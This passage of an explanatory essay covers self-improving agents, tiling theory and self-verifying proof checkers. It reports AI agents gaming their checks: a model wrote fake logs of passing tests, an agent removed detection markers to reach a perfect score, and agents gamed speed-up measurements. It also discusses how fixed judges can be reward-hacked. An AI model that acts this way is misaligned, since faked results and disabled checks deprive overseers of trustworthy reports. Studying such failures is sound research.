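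The agent's average error rate can shrink to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. If it made a mistake in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it would make 20 mistakes in the first million rounds, an error rate of 0.002%. That is good enough when each decision matters equally little, but not when a single mistake could lead the agent to make a change it can never undo.

The further conditions come in three versions, each with its own price:

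- What the agent does in one situation is no evidence about what it does in the other, and one of its options in the first situation is best whatever it does in the second.
- The action that the agent actually takes in the first situation is best whatever it does in the second. The agent may then settle on a policy that is not the best one overall.
- The agent commits itself to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

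The first version is hard to accept for an agent whose choices all come from one program, as the red and green buttons illustrate. The third doesn't need that assumption, and it lets the agent learn what a modification would achieve without making it. For example, the agent can sell on some evenings to find out what rewiring itself to sell would be worth. But it has to try the bad combinations too, and one of them could be fatal. It also needs the average result of each combination to stay the same over time, so Yudkowsky's objection to testing applies here.

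This result gives the agent a reason to trust its later choices, namely that choices made in the same way have gone well before. It does not yet cover a parent that builds a separate child, because the proof relies on the earlier and later choices using the same set of estimates. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when the successor learns separately and has its own estimates.

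Demski discusses the accuracy of an agent's estimates in *Coherent Care*, a later essay written during a search for the next tiling theorem. A decision problem is "calibrated" for an agent if the agent's probabilities match what actually happens when it faces the problem. Demski thinks it is unfair to blame a decision method for results caused by false information. Calibration would rule out the agent that expects 50 from its evening choice and gets 6. But Demski acknowledges that agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances and that learning from evidence does not always correct them. Demski would drop the assumption of calibration only if a realistic guarantee about how agents learn could replace it.

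## How self-improving systems and proof checkers are trusted in practice

Nobody has overcome the Löbian obstacle for agents that require proof, but researchers have built programs that improve their own code and proof checkers that verify parts of themselves. The programs are evidence of how well an agent can do without waiting for proof, and the checkers are evidence of how much a system loses by being unable to prove itself consistent.

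### The Gödel machine

One well-known design, published ten years before the work on tiling, does require a proof before the system changes itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The program contains axioms about its hardware, its environment, its initial code and its utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the present program. When the machine finds both, it switches. The replacement can differ from the original in every part, including the proof searcher.

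If the machine leaves its program as it is, it keeps searching. Suppose a rewrite worth 10 would stop the machine from finding one worth 15, which it would otherwise reach a minute later. Waiting is then worth about 15, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best it could have made, given its axioms, its resources and the way its search began.

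The machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. People adopt changes without such proofs all the time, by trying them out, although Schmidhuber thought the limitation should not worry us because, if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding tools to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. A testing tool designed for one setup may hinder the agent in another, so its value depends on how the model was trained and on the task. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms from which to derive the language model's behavior, and nobody knows how to write them.

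This is the main reason the Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design. The Löbian obstacle would also arise if the value of a rewrite depended on proofs that the new program had not yet found. But a real machine would get stuck much earlier, trying to prove that a new tool is useful.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, whose Python code lets a language model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes, and the system improves only the code around it. Each round has four steps:

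1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. Another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

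Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and 80 rounds on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent from the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
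| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Letting improved agents make the later changes raised scores by about 10 percentage points on each benchmark. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%. These scores come from the tasks that guided the search, which inflates them somewhat. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%.

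A Gödel machine that began with the same agent and found no useful proofs would have stayed at 20% on SWE-bench, because it changes itself only after proving that the change is useful.

The rewrites were unreliable. Only 51.3% of the agents that the system generated on SWE-bench could still edit code. Two ancestors of the best agent also scored lower than their parents, and a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. The failures wasted some computing time but did little other harm, because the agents ran in isolated environments and the archive still held their parents. The case for proof is strongest for changes that nobody can undo, which this system never had to make.

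### An agent that defeated its test

The language model in these experiments sometimes faked its tool use. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, describes a case in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* where the model wrote a log showing that unit tests had passed, though it had never run them. The log then became part of the text the model was working from, and the model continued as if its code had passed.

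Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix its own habit of inventing tool output. Their program inserted special markers in the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool. Agents scored between 0 and 2, with higher scores for inventing less. One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the check found no invented output. The agents could not see the check's code, and Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming was more common when they could. The researchers caught this case by reading the record of changes.

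A proof would have prevented this only if it had established the right property. Removing the markers does raise the score, so a Gödel machine whose utility was that score might have proved the rewrite beneficial and adopted it. Requiring a proof that the agent no longer invented tool output would have excluded the rewrite, but someone would first have had to define inventing tool output without leaving the same loophole. Yudkowsky's example of an AI built to produce smiles has the same problem.

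### Who judges the successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to produce instructions for the next change. A designer could add a second system to improve that procedure, but then the second system would be fixed, and so on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, call this an infinite regress of meta-levels. They avoid it by putting the part that makes changes inside the program it changes. The regress never starts if the process can be applied directly, as with a rule of inference. The resulting agents improved at tasks such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and some of their methods of improvement carried over to grading mathematics. The paper says these results do not yet establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

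In their main experiments, the evaluation and the selection rule were still fixed and external to the agents. The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Neither system runs into the Löbian obstacle, because the agent does not have to approve its successor and the program that does approve it is never replaced. Steinhardt's proposal could avoid the obstacle in a similar way, but with a fixed test that the designers have proved safe.

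*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lists three weaknesses of a fixed judge: benchmarks that become too easy, bias, and reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. Its system lets the evaluators change as well, but there is still a fixed judge one level up, because each new evaluator has to pass a check against correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator.

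### Whether the gains are real

Perhaps the strongest successor so far is AIDE², which improves an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it ran for eight days, proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, each because it raised the agent's average score on data the agent could not see. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

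The agents also cheated less as the run went on, although nobody had selected for this. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the measured speed-up held when the programs were used to train a real model. The starting agent gamed the measurement in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, a difference of about nine cases. The final agent's code also included a repair to a faulty scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one did. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system could have exploited the fault instead. But a system that can repair the scoring of its own work could presumably also corrupt it.

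In this run, the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites. To test whether the improved agents were also better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues had one of them propose the rewrites in three further runs, and the engineers' agent propose them in three others. The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent, too close to tell which was better.

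Gains do not always carry over to new tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with newer language models, alongside a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The successor judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it from tests. With one of the two language models, Ren and colleagues got these average results over three runs:

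| System | Selection tasks | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The first two systems gained more than 26 points on the tasks they used for selection and almost nothing elsewhere. More of the gains carried over with the other language model. In the original experiments, the agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot, perhaps because the starting agent was so basic that many of its faults were general.

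Ren and colleagues' own system, ELITE, never tests a new agent on programming tasks. A language model reads up to seven rewrites of the same parent and combines the ones that fit together. A simple program then checks that the result loads, runs and can call its tools. Without these checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The model could apparently choose good improvements by reading a successor's code, but it could not reliably tell when the successor was broken.

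### Chains of seven and chains of a billion

None of these experiments comes close to measuring the reliability that Fallenstein wanted for a billion rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run. Even if all seven were harmless, including in ways nobody tested, that would establish with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 35% of such rewrites do harm. The experiments also measure average scores, and a rewrite that raises the average could still make a rare disaster more likely.

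*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) proposes a way to limit the chance that a system ever accepts a rewrite that is not an improvement in a whole chain of rewrites. The designer chooses the limit, say 1%, and divides it among the rewrites. The first might get 0.5%, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125% and so on, so the total never exceeds 1%. A commenter had suggested this falling series of risks to Fallenstein, and the paper adds a method for making the risks fall. Because each rewrite needs stronger evidence than the last, the system will reject more real improvements or spend longer testing.

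The guarantee holds only if each test is statistically valid given everything before it, and it covers only the measure the designer specified. The agent that removed the markers would therefore have passed with strong evidence. The paper includes only a short demonstration and states that the error rate over long chains has not yet been established.

### Proof checkers that verify themselves

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows the rules of a certain logic. Checkers make far fewer mistakes than people, but they have bugs. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison recalls an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, when in fact the prover had a bug.

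In HOL Light, any part of the program may search for proofs, but only a kernel of about 400 lines can create a theorem. The child agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has the same division between a searcher and a simple checker. Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. If its logic, HOL, is consistent, Gödel's second theorem prevents it from proving so. Harrison proved two similar results:

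- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs interpret the logic's statements as statements about sets. HOL starts from a basic collection of individuals and builds further collections from it, such as the collection of all its subsets. Without the axiom of infinity, there may be just one individual, so every collection is finite and a single infinite set can contain them all. With the axiom, there are infinitely many individuals and each successive collection of subsets is larger than the last. HOL cannot prove that any one set is big enough to contain the whole series. The extra axiom states that such a set exists, which ordinary set theory can prove.

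In both results a stronger theory proves a weaker one consistent, as PA+1 does for PA. Harrison thinks the results are still worth having, because almost all the bugs in programs of this family have come from renaming variables. For example, a careless substitution can turn a function that always returns some fixed value x into one that returns its input, if the input is also called x. Bugs like this lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a correctness proof for the weaker logic rules them out. The main thing left unproved is that the axiom of infinity is safe, which HOL Light's users never worried about.

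A bug might also have caused HOL Light to accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Harrison answers that it would be a strange coincidence if a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere showed up in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a checker with a similar logic but very different code, which is unlikely to have the same bug. These are good reasons to worry less about programming errors, but they don't address doubts about the logic itself.

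Harrison's proof assumes that the compiler, the operating system and the hardware work. It also leaves out the rules for introducing definitions and simplifies some features of the programming language. One of those features leaves a known gap in the kernel's protection. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later covered definitions in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* and proved that an actual implementation of the kernel follows the rules.

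Lean, a proof checker that many mathematicians use, has a kernel written in C++. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a second complete checker in Lean itself. It takes 20% to 50% longer than the original and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Because it is written in Lean, people can use Lean to prove theorems about it, and Carneiro reports first steps towards a proof that it follows Lean's rules correctly. Gödel's theorem prevents Lean, if consistent, from proving that its rules are consistent, but it does not rule out this proof, since a program can follow inconsistent rules correctly. Carneiro plans to use the project to help justify future changes to Lean's kernel, which is a modest practical case of approving a successor.

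Researchers have used Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq, to verify a checker for Rocq's own core language. The proof assumes that every calculation in that language eventually stops. The verified checker compares expressions by calculating with them, so without this assumption the researchers could not prove that it always finishes. Because the assumption also implies that the logic is consistent, Rocq cannot prove it, so the researchers added it as an axiom.

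All of these checkers do their ordinary work without a proof of their own consistency. Such a proof would not change which proofs they accept, so when a checker lacks one, the only consequence is that a demand for proof goes unmet.

### New models from AI companies

AI companies also rely on measurement when they judge models that earlier models helped to build. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adapts the company's internal rules for managing the most serious risks to new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI also wants international agreement on how to measure capabilities and preserve human control, and on when development should slow down or stop. It quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution" because AI may come to improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites benchmarks such as one that tests whether a model can reproduce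 the results of published papers, on which AI systems went from about 20% to nearly perfect scores in fifteen months. It adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies. Such evidence can show what a new model can do and how fast models are changing, but it is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in situations unlike the tests. If older models help to write or mark the tests, new models are also no longer judged by a fixed standard.
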